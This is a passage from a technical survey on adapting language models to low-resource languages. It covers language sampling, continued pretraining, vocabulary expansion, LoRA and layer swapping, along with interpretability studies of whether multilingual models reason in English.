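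Tran and Bisazza (2019), in *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Pre-trained Multilingual Sentence Representations*, got similarly uneven results. Their single parser beat the best specialised systems from a 2018 competition in all six of the competition's truly low-resource languages, but transfer to some other languages failed under every condition they tried.

Adding languages to a model helps only up to a point. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues found that low-resource languages gained when a model went from 7 to 15 languages, but after that scores fell for all languages. Average accuracy on XNLI dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100 in a model of the same size. They called this decline the "curse of multilinguality" and found that a larger model reduces it.

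A few labelled examples in the target language often help more. In Lauscher and colleagues' experiments, ten labelled sentences raised multilingual BERT's average parsing score from 53 to 67, and 1,000 raised it to 83. They estimated that labelling 1,000 sentences would cost about $280. On XNLI, 1,000 local examples added only about two points, and accuracy still depended mostly on the English data. It dropped from 68 to 40 when the model was trained on the local examples alone. For recognising names, leaving out the English training made almost no difference.

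### What survives in 2026, and what each technique needs

Aligned word vectors are now rarely used to transfer a task. In 2020, Lauscher and colleagues already described them as the previous state of the art. Some methods for adapting large language models still use the idea of giving a trained model new token vectors.

Projection is still used for labels on particular words, usually with machine translation. García Ferrero describes a 2022 version that translates an English dataset and moves its labels to the translation with a transformer-based alignment program. *PAXQA* (2023) applies projection to question answering, where the program has to find the answer's words in the other language.

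Developers also still build multilingual encoders like multilingual BERT and XLM-R. *MrBERT* (2026) describes one trained on 6.1 trillion tokens in 35 European languages, along with code and mathematics. About 67% of the tokens are English and 0.01% are Irish, so the training data for new encoders can be as uneven across languages as it was for older ones.

Large language models have made translation the most flexible of the four techniques. A developer can ask one to translate a training set, or to write new labelled examples directly in the target language, and then train a small, cheap classifier on the output. The findings on translation artefacts call for caution here, because generated text can also differ from what people write. A speaker of the language still needs to check the labels. Often the developer can skip training and give the large model the task with a few examples, which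 worked best for Setswana sentiment. A small classifier still makes sense for processing millions of tweets, or when the text cannot be sent to an outside service.

| Technique | Needs in the target language | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation projection | Parallel text, or a translator to produce it | A label lands on the wrong word |
| Aligned word vectors | Raw text and a dictionary | A related word takes the place of the translation |
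| Translate-train and translate-test | A translator | The meaning or style changes, but the label stays |
| Zero-shot transfer | A multilingual model pretrained on enough raw text | Accuracy collapses when the language is distant or has little text |

A translator is usually the hardest of these to build from scratch, because it normally has to be trained on parallel text. In 2018, Conneau, Lample and colleagues found more than 500,000 public sentence pairs for each of twelve languages but only 42,000 for Swahili, from a news site and translations of the Quran. Raw text is easier to find, but Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues report that a BERT-style model usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of it, and their own web collection had only about 100 megabytes of Oromo. For a language with so little text, a dictionary may be the only one of these resources available, and word-by-word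 translation may be the most practical way to use English labels.

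## How is an English-centred language model adapted to another language?

A large language model handles many tasks, so a set of labelled tweets is not enough to adapt one to Swahili. A developer can change the mix of languages in pretraining, train a finished model further on Swahili text, add Swahili tokens to its vocabulary, fine-tune it on instructions, or change only the prompt. Few organisations pretrain large models from scratch, and others have to start from the language mix those organisations chose.

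### Sampling languages for pretraining

If developers draw training text in proportion to how much of it exists, English takes up most of the training. They usually soften this by raising each language's share to a power α between 0 and 1, as in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (2019). If language i has n_i sentences, which make up a share p_i of the total, the chance of drawing the next sentence from it is

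q_i = p_i^α ÷ (p_1^α + p_2^α + … + p_N^α)

Each language's chance is then proportional to n_i^α. The table shows these chances for a collection of 90 million English, 9 million Turkish and 1 million Swahili sentences.

| α | English | Turkish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural proportions) | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 70.3% | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| 0.3 | 56.8% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
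| 0 (equal shares) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

If a model trained on 100 million sentences with α set to 0.3, it would see each Swahili sentence about 15 times and miss more than a third of the English ones. Too much repetition makes a model overfit the small language, and too little English makes it underfit English, which is why *mT5* (2020) calls choosing α a zero-sum game. Multilingual BERT used an α of 0.7. Conneau and colleagues found that higher values helped English and French while lower values helped Swahili and Urdu, and they chose 0.3 for XLM-R as the best compromise.

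English training data may harm a model's other languages only when it replaces data in those languages. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models on 30 languages, varying the share of English. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, the models' predictions in the other languages held steady until English passed about 40%, then got worse. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, those predictions hardly worsened, even with 60% English. A developer with a fixed computing budget still faces the trade-off, because an English token takes as much computation to process as a Swahili one.

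### The curse of multilinguality

A model of fixed size scores lower as it covers more languages, a decline known as the curse of multilinguality. Conneau and colleagues partly offset it by widening the model. A 30-language model with 960 numbers per token vector matched a 7-language model with 768. At 100 languages, even 1,152 numbers were not enough, which the team attributed to keeping the vocabulary at 150,000 tokens.

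Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, used 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, to study how languages affect each other. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts in training.) For the curse, they fitted this formula:

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^a + B × K^−0.04 ÷ D^b

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text in a language. K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens per language, and the other letters are constants. The positive exponent 0.11 means that a model must be larger to cover more languages. The negative exponent −0.04 means that adding languages slightly reduces the text required in each one, because training on the other languages helps.

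According to the fitted formula, going from 25 languages to 100 without losing quality requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which is about 3.8 times the computation (1.4 × 2.74). Each language gets about 32% less text than before, because the total grows 2.74 times while the number of languages grows four times. The calculation assumes equal amounts of text for every language and does not account for repeated text, so it is optimistic for languages with too little text to make up an equal share.

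Foroutan and colleagues found no significant "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages makes a model worse. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages, with English always making up 40% of the data. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When smaller languages were sampled more heavily, equivalent to an α of about 0.3, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707 and loss in the other languages rose by up to about 0.1. They attribute these increases to limited model capacity and the poor quality of much text in the smallest languages, rather than to the number of languages.

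The result for natural proportions comes from an easy test, however, because the languages added last have so little text that they barely change the mix. Developers could truthfully say that such a model was trained on 400 languages even if it had not learned the last hundred.

### Which languages help or hurt each other

Longpre and colleagues also measured transfer between pairs of languages. They trained a model on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens and noted its loss. Then they trained a second model on equal parts of the target and another language, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss:

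transfer score = 2 − (tokens for the bilingual model ÷ tokens for the single-language model)

If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them are in the target language and the score is 0, so the other language made no difference. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the other language slowed learning of the target language.

The team measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other training results. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main analysis, followed by French (16), Spanish (13) and, more surprisingly, Hebrew (11). Related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Indonesian and Malay, helped each other. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every language they were paired with.

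A shared script mattered more than a shared language family. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both averages are negative, so a typical partner language slows learning when there is plenty of text in the target language. The benefit was often one-sided. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, but Chinese and Farsi did not, and across all pairs the correlation between scores in the two directions was −0.11.

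A closely related language is not always a better main training language than English. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on groups of Slavic and Cyrillic-script languages, with English, Russian or both as the main language. English and Russian worked equally well until the main language made up about 60% of the text, at which point Russian became slightly better. Splitting the main language's share between English and Russian worked best. Similarity to the main language seems to matter most when the smaller languages have very little text of their own.

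### Continued pretraining and forgetting

Continued pretraining means training a finished model further on raw text in the target language. Longpre and colleagues compared this with starting from scratch, using models of 2 billion parameters. Starting from a multilingual model worked better when training on fewer than 144 billion tokens, and starting from scratch worked better above 283 billion. The crossover point fell between these figures and depended on the language. The exact figures would change with a different starting model, but few languages have nearly that much text.

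Training on the new language alone can damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) demonstrated this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They took Llama 2, an English-centric model whose original training text was less than 0.005% Basque, and trained it on a Basque collection of 4.7 billion tokens, both alone and in a mix that was 20% English.

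They also built a test that involves no particular language. A prompt might contain "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", followed by "19, 81, 88:", and the model has to infer that the answer is the largest number.

| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Basque perplexity | Basque exam and reading tasks | Number and letter patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
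| Basque and 20% English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| English in the first 10% of steps only | 3.08 | 35.1% | 42.9% |

Both main versions learned to predict Basque text about equally well, but the version trained without English hardly improved on Basque tasks. Its score on the pattern test fell almost to zero within the first few steps and only partly recovered. Its parameters changed more in the first ten steps than the other version's did in the whole run. The model had apparently learned Basque but lost much of its ability to follow examples in a prompt.

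Including English only at the start prevented most of the damage in Basque and Arabic, but in Indonesian it worked less well than including English throughout. The benefit of including English also depended on the starting model. Llama 3.1, which handled Basque much better to begin with, scored 55.8% when adapted with English and 54.8% without it.

Replay means mixing earlier training data into later training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes it as the most widely used defence against forgetting when developers specialise a model in any new kind of text. Developers who adapt a model to Basque might leave English out to make room for more Basque, and checking perplexity alone would not reveal the mistake.

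### New tokens and their first vectors

Continued pretraining does not change the tokenizer, so a model can become good at Hindi while its tokenizer still splits Hindi text into too many tokens. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) distinguishes vocabulary replacement, which swaps in a new vocabulary, from vocabulary expansion, which keeps all the old tokens and adds new ones. Expansion is the safer choice for a developer who wants to preserve the model's English ability.

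Developers have usually trained a separate tokenizer on the target language and added to the original tokenizer any tokens it lacked. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) instead continues the original tokenizer's byte-pair merging on text in the new language. This produced fewer tokens for the same text than the usual method.

Each new token needs a vector before training can start. In *Beyond Initialization Loss*, Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 ways to set these vectors. They added 25,600 Hindi tokens to a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, in which only 1,569 of the original 131,072 tokens contained Hindi's script.

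A common default gives all new tokens nearly the same vector, close to the average of the whole old vocabulary. The best methods instead averaged the vectors of the pieces that the old tokenizer would have used. If a tokenizer splits the Swahili "wananchi" into "wa", "nan" and "chi", the vector for a new single token is

v(wananchi) = ⅓ v(wa) + ⅓ v(nan) + ⅓ v(chi)

The NVIDIA model has one set of vectors for reading tokens and another for predicting them. Equal weights worked best for the reading vectors, while weights proportional to the length of each piece (2/8, 3/8 and 3/8 here) worked slightly better for the prediction vectors. Averaging also shortens vectors, so the team scaled up the reading vectors to the typical length of existing Hindi ones.

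After 500 training steps, the model with these vectors answered 57.0% of Hindi exam questions correctly, compared with 32.0% for the default. The default took 3,500 steps to reach 56.4%. More elaborate methods, which borrowed vectors from words with similar meanings, did worse than simple averaging.

Expanding the vocabulary made the model more efficient but no more accurate. After about 50 billion tokens of further training, half Hindi and half English, the expanded model scored 63.8% in Hindi, against 63.6% for the model without new tokens. It needed 35.9% fewer tokens for Hindi text and ran the tests 24.5% faster. Its English score was almost unchanged.

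Other projects have had less success. *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish models, expanded Llama's vocabulary from 128,000 to 154,000 tokens and used the same kind of averaging. The expanded models scored lower than models that kept the old vocabulary and trained on the full Polish collection. The amount of training may also have differed, so the new tokens may not have caused the lower scores. *PLLuM* followed an earlier study, which found that about 10,000 new tokens and 200 million training tokens were enough but warned that this depended heavily on the language and the model.

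A recently proposed method permanently ties part of each new vector to the vector of a matching English word. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) reports that this needs only an eighth as many parameters as ordinary vocabulary expansion. The method may work less well for words with no English counterpart, such as the Korean "ppaeda".

### Adapters and low-rank updates

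Updating every parameter takes a lot of memory and makes forgetting more likely. Developers can instead freeze the model and train a small addition, called an adapter. Early adapters were extra modules between the layers. A developer could train one for each language and switch between them.

The most common version today is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

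new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they would contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The small number of columns in B limits how much the correction can change the model.

That limit also has drawbacks. When Elhady and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Basque alone with LoRA, the model kept most of its ability to follow patterns but barely improved on Basque tasks. Such a small correction may be too restrictive for learning an almost unknown language. It is better suited to teaching a task in a language the model already handles.

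### Combining a language expert with a task expert

A developer may have English maths problems and general Swahili instructions but no Swahili maths problems. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 on English maths data (the maths expert) and another on general instructions in the target language (the language expert). They then built a new model from the layers of both. They took roughly the first three to five of the 32 layers and up to two of the final layers from the language expert, and most of the middle layers from the maths expert. Where these sections met, they could average the two experts' layers.

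They chose this arrangement after finding that they could undo the training of the maths expert's outer layers without losing its gains. Earlier research had also linked the outer layers to particular languages. The test was a set of school maths problems that people had translated from English. These are average scores with the default arrangement:

| Language | Original model | Language expert | Maths expert | Swapped layers |
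|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 32.4% |
| Telugu | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 22.7% |
| Bengali | 29.2% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 37.1% |
| Japanese | 33.6% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 38.5% |

Swapping layers helped in Swahili and Telugu, but the maths expert alone was better in Japanese and slightly better in Bengali. The Japanese expert had learned little from its training, so its layers could add little. In Swahili, a single model trained on both datasets together averaged 32.1%, almost as good as swapping.

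Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with four models in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The original models averaged 19.0%. Training on mixed data raised the average to 20.4%, and layer swapping raised it to 21.5%. With LoRA, mixed data reached 19.7% and layer swapping 20.8%. Oddly, training all the layers and then discarding the unwanted ones worked better than training only the layers to be kept.

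Layer swapping was therefore the best method on average, but it improved accuracy only slightly. The original models answered about 78% of the same problems correctly in English, so swapping closed less than a twentieth of the gap.

### Do English and target-language adapters learn the same thing?

Layer swapping relies on maths learned in English being useful in another language. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, tested how closely training in English matches training in the target language. For each of three models of about 8 or 9 billion parameters, they trained a LoRA adapter on 5,000 English examples and others on 5,000 examples in each target language, from translations of the same data. They then blended pairs of adapters in steps of one tenth:

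blend = (1 − t) × English adapter + t × target-language adapter

They tested every blend in the target language. If the score stays level from t = 0 (the English adapter) to t = 1 (the other adapter), the English adapter is already as good as the other, and the two solutions are close enough to mix without lowering the score. The paper calls such a pair linearly connected. A dip in the middle means the two solutions are incompatible, and a steady climb means the English adapter lacks something the other has.

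Most pairs of adapters were connected for natural language inference and question answering, but most maths pairs were not. With Llama in Bengali and Qwen in Thai, the score dipped between two adapters that were about equally good. With Qwen in Bengali and Swahili, it rose towards the target-language adapter. English examples may therefore be an adequate substitute for target-language ones in some tasks but not others.

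The maths result is based on only those four of the 27 pairs. The team excluded the other 23 because their target-language adapters, fine-tuned on 5,000 translated maths problems, did worse at maths in that language than the original model. Every pair for the other two tasks passed the same check, so the comparison between tasks is less even than it looks.

Lee and colleagues then tried to repair the English adapters with 500 maths problems in the target language, changing only a third of the layers at a time. Changing the first or the middle third connected most pairs, while changing the last third helped least. Repairing the middle third with another 500 English problems also reduced the average dip from 10.2 points to 8.4 and raised accuracy from 46.8% to 47.8%. This needs no target-language data, but a gain of one point across four pairs is too small to rely on.

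### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with suitable answers, which turns a model that continues text into one that responds to users. A model is usually trained on the new language first and instruction-tuned afterwards. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, compared this order with others for Basque, using 18 versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

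No large set of Basque instructions existed, so researchers generated four million in English with Llama and translated them with a version of Llama adapted to Basque. They trained on only a million, which gave better results overall. Besides running benchmarks, they collected 12,890 judgements from about 1,680 people, who compared pairs of answers to their own Basque prompts. A higher preference score means that people chose a model's answers more often.

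| Model | Basque benchmarks | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 50.8% | 722 |
| With Basque text and English instructions | 62.3% | 1038 |
| With Basque text and translated Basque instructions | 61.5% | 1050 |
| With Basque text and both kinds of instructions | 62.4% | 1050 |
| 70 billion parameters, with Basque text and English instructions | 77.5% | 1141 |
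| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 1188 |

Raw Basque text made the largest difference. Instructions in either language helped, but their language mattered much less, and the preference scores of the three adapted 8-billion-parameter models are too close to tell apart. Basque text without instructions weakened the model's ability to respond to requests, and its preference score was nearly 100 points lower, although benchmark results barely showed the loss.

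Starting from the version of Llama that could already follow English instructions also worked better than starting from the plain version. People rated the Basque of the largest adapted model about as highly as that of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, even though the adapted model's training included no Basque instructions. However, adaptation made the versions built on the instruction-following Llama worse in English and Spanish.

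All the Basque instructions were machine translations of English ones, so the experiments do not show whether instructions written by Basque speakers would work better. The team proposes testing this in future work. Translated instructions also reflect the topics and situations of the English originals, and a benchmark of general knowledge would probably not detect this.

### Translate, answer, translate back

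A user with no access to the model's parameters can still ask it to work through English. *Left Behind* compared this English pivot with direct questions in Kazakh and Mongolian. Graders scored each answer for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Total scores changed as follows:

| Models | Kazakh, direct | Kazakh, through English | Mongolian, direct | Mongolian, through English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
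| Five English-first models | 88.2% | 87.1% | 87.3% | 86.7% |
| Two bilingual models | 79.2% | 81.3% | 75.3% | 79.7% |
| Aya Expanse | 15.7% | 20.0% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

The bilingual models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, gained 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian, as rounded in the paper. "Bilingual" here means trained on a large share of Chinese alongside English, not specially trained in Kazakh or Mongolian. The English-first models lost 1.1 points in Kazakh and 0.7 in Mongolian. The paper suggests that these models already use English internally, so writing out the steps adds nothing. They also had less room to improve.

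The test used only 50 questions and two bilingual models, and another language model did much of the grading. Different answers to a few questions could have produced gains of this size. The method also shortened Kazakh answers from an average of 128 words to 79 across all the models.

Aya Expanse often answered in Kyrgyz when it should have used Kazakh. *Left Behind* treats this as the failure of a model made for more than 100 languages, but Bandarkar and Peng report that Aya Expanse officially covers 23, which include neither Kazakh nor Mongolian. Translating through English cannot make up for a model's very poor grasp of a language, because the model still has to interpret the question and write the final answer in that language.

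### Data and computing power

The methods differ enormously in what they require. The figures below come from the experiments described above and are examples rather than minimums.

| Method | Data in the target language | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on a chosen mix | As much raw text as possible | 100 to 225 billion tokens in all, for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters |
| Continued pretraining in Basque | 4.7 billion tokens of raw text | 10,000 steps on 32 A100 processors |
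| Vocabulary expansion in Hindi | About 25 billion tokens of raw text | 7,000 steps on 128 A100 processors |
| Instruction tuning in Basque | 3.5 billion tokens of raw text; translated instructions optional | The raw text plus a million generated instructions |
| Layer swapping | 30,000 to 80,000 general instructions | Two fine-tuning runs, then a merge that needs no training |
| LoRA for one task | None if English examples are enough, otherwise about 5,000 | Three passes over 5,000 examples |
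| Translating through English | None | None, but the model writes extra text for every question |

Basque has only about a million speakers but an unusually good collection of text. The 100 megabytes of Oromo text that Conneau and colleagues gathered probably amount to a few tens of millions of tokens, less than 1% of the Basque collection and well short of even the 200 million that the Polish team's predecessors found sufficient. A developer working on Oromo would have the resources for LoRA, layer swapping or a prompt that goes through English, but all three require a model that already has some ability in Oromo.

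## Do multilingual models think in English?

*Left Behind* found that working through English did not improve the strongest models' answers in Kazakh or Mongolian, and suggests that these models already use English internally. Researchers have looked for signs of this in the hidden calculation that produces each token, which consists of numbers and is not obviously in any language, and in the reasoning text that many recent models write before they answer. The two need separate evidence because a model could calculate in a language-neutral way and still write its reasoning in English.

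### The logit lens

A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, 80 of them in the largest version of Meta's Llama-2. For each token it keeps a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that every layer revises. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list, h, by a matrix U with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

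probabilities of the next token = softmax(U × h)

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies this last step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. It shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens on Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. They wrote prompts that each had one obvious answer. In the translation task, a prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then gives "fleur" (flower), so the next token should be "花". The other tasks were repeating a Chinese word and filling in the missing word in a Chinese sentence.

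When the largest model translated into Chinese, the lens showed nothing meaningful in the first 40 layers. In layers 41 to 70, the top word was usually the English one, such as "flower", although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became the top word only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues found that the hidden states in Llama-2's middle layers had little in common with the output vectors of words in any language. They proposed that these layers represent concepts, which lie nearer to English words because English dominated the training. They did not conclude that the model translates into English, finds the answer and translates it back.

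A toy example shows how this could work. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for the concept of a flower and one for Chinese as the output language. Let the output vector be (3, −1) for "flower" and (2, 3) for "花". A middle layer that encodes the concept but not the language might hold (1, 0). The scores are then 3 and 2, and the lens gives "flower" a probability of 73%. If a later layer changes the state to (1, 1), the scores become 2 and 5, and "花" gets 95%. "Flower" scored higher at first because the English word had a stronger link to the concept, even though no step translated anything into English.

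The tokenizer may add to the effect. When the model had to repeat a French, German or Russian word, English rose first, but when the word was Chinese, English and Chinese rose together. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian words. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the tendency towards English is stronger for languages with few whole-word tokens.

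### The evidence for English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make their main choices in English. They had four models continue sentences in several languages and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Grammatical words such as "du" did not appear in English first.

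For Mandarin, the share of words with an English stage was 71% in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya-23, the model trained on the most languages. The Mandarin figures are the clearest because some words in other languages are spelled the same as in English, such as "water" in Dutch.

These results are correlational. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that researchers may be able to read a language off a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model does use it, they have to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes.

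Schut and colleagues did this with steering vectors. They subtracted the hidden state for one word from that for another, and added the difference while the model was writing:

new h = h + γ × (h for "love" − h for "hate")

The number γ sets the strength of the steering, and the vector in this example should make the text more loving. English vectors steered a model towards a topic most effectively, even when both the prompt and the output were in another language. If the middle layers were neutral between languages, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

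In an earlier test, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text in Llama-3. The difference between "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well as the difference between "Bueno" and "Malo". English vectors might do better in some tests simply because the model has seen English words far more often and represents them more precisely. The steering experiments therefore show that English representations can control output in other languages, but not that the model normally processes other languages through English.

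### The evidence for shared concepts

The semantic hub hypothesis is that a model's middle layers place inputs with the same meaning close together, whatever their language, and the last layers turn the result back into words. Wu and colleagues found that the hidden states for English sentences and their Chinese translations were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. This was true even of BLOOM, which has no dominant training language. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the logit lens showed Chinese in the middle layers when the input was English.

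The hub also seems to include material that is not in any human language, such as arithmetic. Given "4=1+", a model would normally continue with "3". Wu and colleagues steered the model by adding the difference between the hidden states for the English words "two" and "three" to its own hidden states. With enough steering, the model wrote "2+1" in over 90% of cases, so the sum still equaled 4.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether a concept and its language can vary independently. They ran Llama-2 on two prompts, one translating "book" from German to Italian and the other translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at one layer from the first run into the second, a technique called activation patching.

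| Layer at which they copied the state | Most likely next word |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) |

In the middle row, the language has changed but the concept has not, so the model apparently determines the output language before the concept.

Next, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the same concept over five input languages, none of them English. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

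average state = concept + average of the five language parts

and the concept should survive. If concept and language were inseparable, the average should be a muddle. In fact the model translated the averaged concept into Chinese better than a concept from a single language. The same happened in the other models they tested, including Aya-23. This is causal evidence that models use a representation shared between languages, at least for simple nouns.

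However, it does not rule out an English pivot. If the model had turned all five words into something like the English "book", the average would also have worked.

Word order offers a better way to separate the two accounts. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) used the lens on translations from German into French, where "the red apple" becomes "la pomme rouge". The middle layers of Llama 3 showed the English word "apple", following French word order, rather than "red", which comes first in English. French word order was in place before the French word appeared, so the model was not producing an English sentence and then translating it. Patching confirmed that word order usually comes first, then language, then concept. The effect of word order alone was small, and it was negligible in mGPT, a model with balanced training data.

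English still has a special position when a model selects its output language. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), changing hidden states at a single layer switched 76–97% of outputs to English, while a similar change towards a closely related language had almost no effect. That experiment concerns the language of the output, not of the reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and, according to *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), found language-neutral circuits alongside language-specific ones, with English often dominant when languages compete.

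### Training data and language-specific neurons

If training data causes the lean towards English, models trained on different data should lean differently. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared three models on Japanese tasks. Llama showed English in its middle layers. Swallow, a Llama model with further training on Japanese, showed noticeable Japanese there as well. LLM-jp, which learned from English and Japanese together, showed almost no English when it repeated Japanese words or completed Japanese sentences.

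Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, found a mixture of languages in Aya-23. When the model translated from English to Chinese, the lens also showed Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English was still the strongest language. The comparisons between these models are correlational because the models differ in more than their training data, but the results are consistent.

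Another approach is to look for neurons that matter for only one language. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons, defined as single rows or columns of a model's parameter matrices, whose removal clearly changed the model's output on text in a given language. Across 20 models and six languages, usually fewer than 1% of neurons qualified. Some of these mattered in all six languages, and others in only some of them.

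Switching off either group of neurons badly damaged the models' predictions, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. This shows that the chosen neurons causally affect the predictions, which is not very surprising, since the team had picked them for their effect on the output. The proportion of shared neurons rose from one generation of a model to the next, along with scores in other languages. This is only a correlation, and a neuron that the model uses for every language could still have a function shaped by English.

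### When the measuring methods disagree

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same hidden states. The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which adds a correction learned for each layer so that the result matches the model's final output. The third did not use output words and instead identified the language whose typical hidden states were most similar to each new state.

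The ordinary lens found the most English. In Llama 3.1, it still showed a lot of English in layers where the third method already favoured the language of the question. The tuned lens also showed little English, but it learns to predict the model's final output, so it may miss English used in intermediate layers. Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot tell which method is right, and they tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

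The lens results alone are therefore weak evidence that models think in English. The patching and word-order experiments are more consistent with a concept space shared across languages, and the Chinese and Japanese models suggest that this space is biased towards whichever language dominated training.

### Why written reasoning drifts into English

Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve a model's written reasoning. For each problem, the model writes several solutions and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the language of the reasoning, so if attempts in English succeed more often, the model learns to reason in English more often.

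*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* trained three small models on translated school maths problems and measured both their accuracy and the share of words in the target language. The paper calls the result cross-lingual collapse. One of the models, OLMo 2, is mainly English, while the other two are more multilingual.

| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Target-language words before | Target-language words after |
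|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, Ukrainian | 7.4% | 45.2% | 75.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2, Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 82.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.2, Thai | 58.3% | 74.6% | 94.2% | 84.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, Thai | 36.6% | 68.3% | 87.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.2, Japanese | 56.0% | 62.6% | 97.0% | 96.4% |

The paper attributes the differences between languages to how much training text each one has. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Ukrainian collapsed in Llama but not in Qwen, while Thai collapsed in Qwen but not in Llama. Llama also gained 16 points in Thai while still reasoning mostly in Thai, so a large improvement does not always require a switch to English.

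Training on harder problems can make a model switch languages. After Qwen trained on the school problems, 94% of its words were Korean, but that fell to 14.5% when the team added harder ones. Its accuracy on a difficult maths test rose from 27.1% to 46.7%.

The team could prevent most of the collapse by rewarding the model for staying in Ukrainian, though accuracy then improved somewhat less. Making Llama's attempts less random also kept about 81% of its words in Ukrainian. With this change, it still gained about 12 of the 17 points on the school problems, but fewer than 2 of the 12 on the difficult test. The model also explores fewer solutions when its attempts are less random, so language may not account for the whole loss. The experiments show that the reward, the difficulty of the problems and the randomness of the attempts affect which language a model reasons in.

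### The English pivot in agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps and can call tools, such as a calculator or a translator. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, gave agents the same tasks in 41 languages and compared the sequences of tool calls. Even two runs in one language can differ, so they calculated

retention = agreement between languages ÷ agreement between two runs in one language

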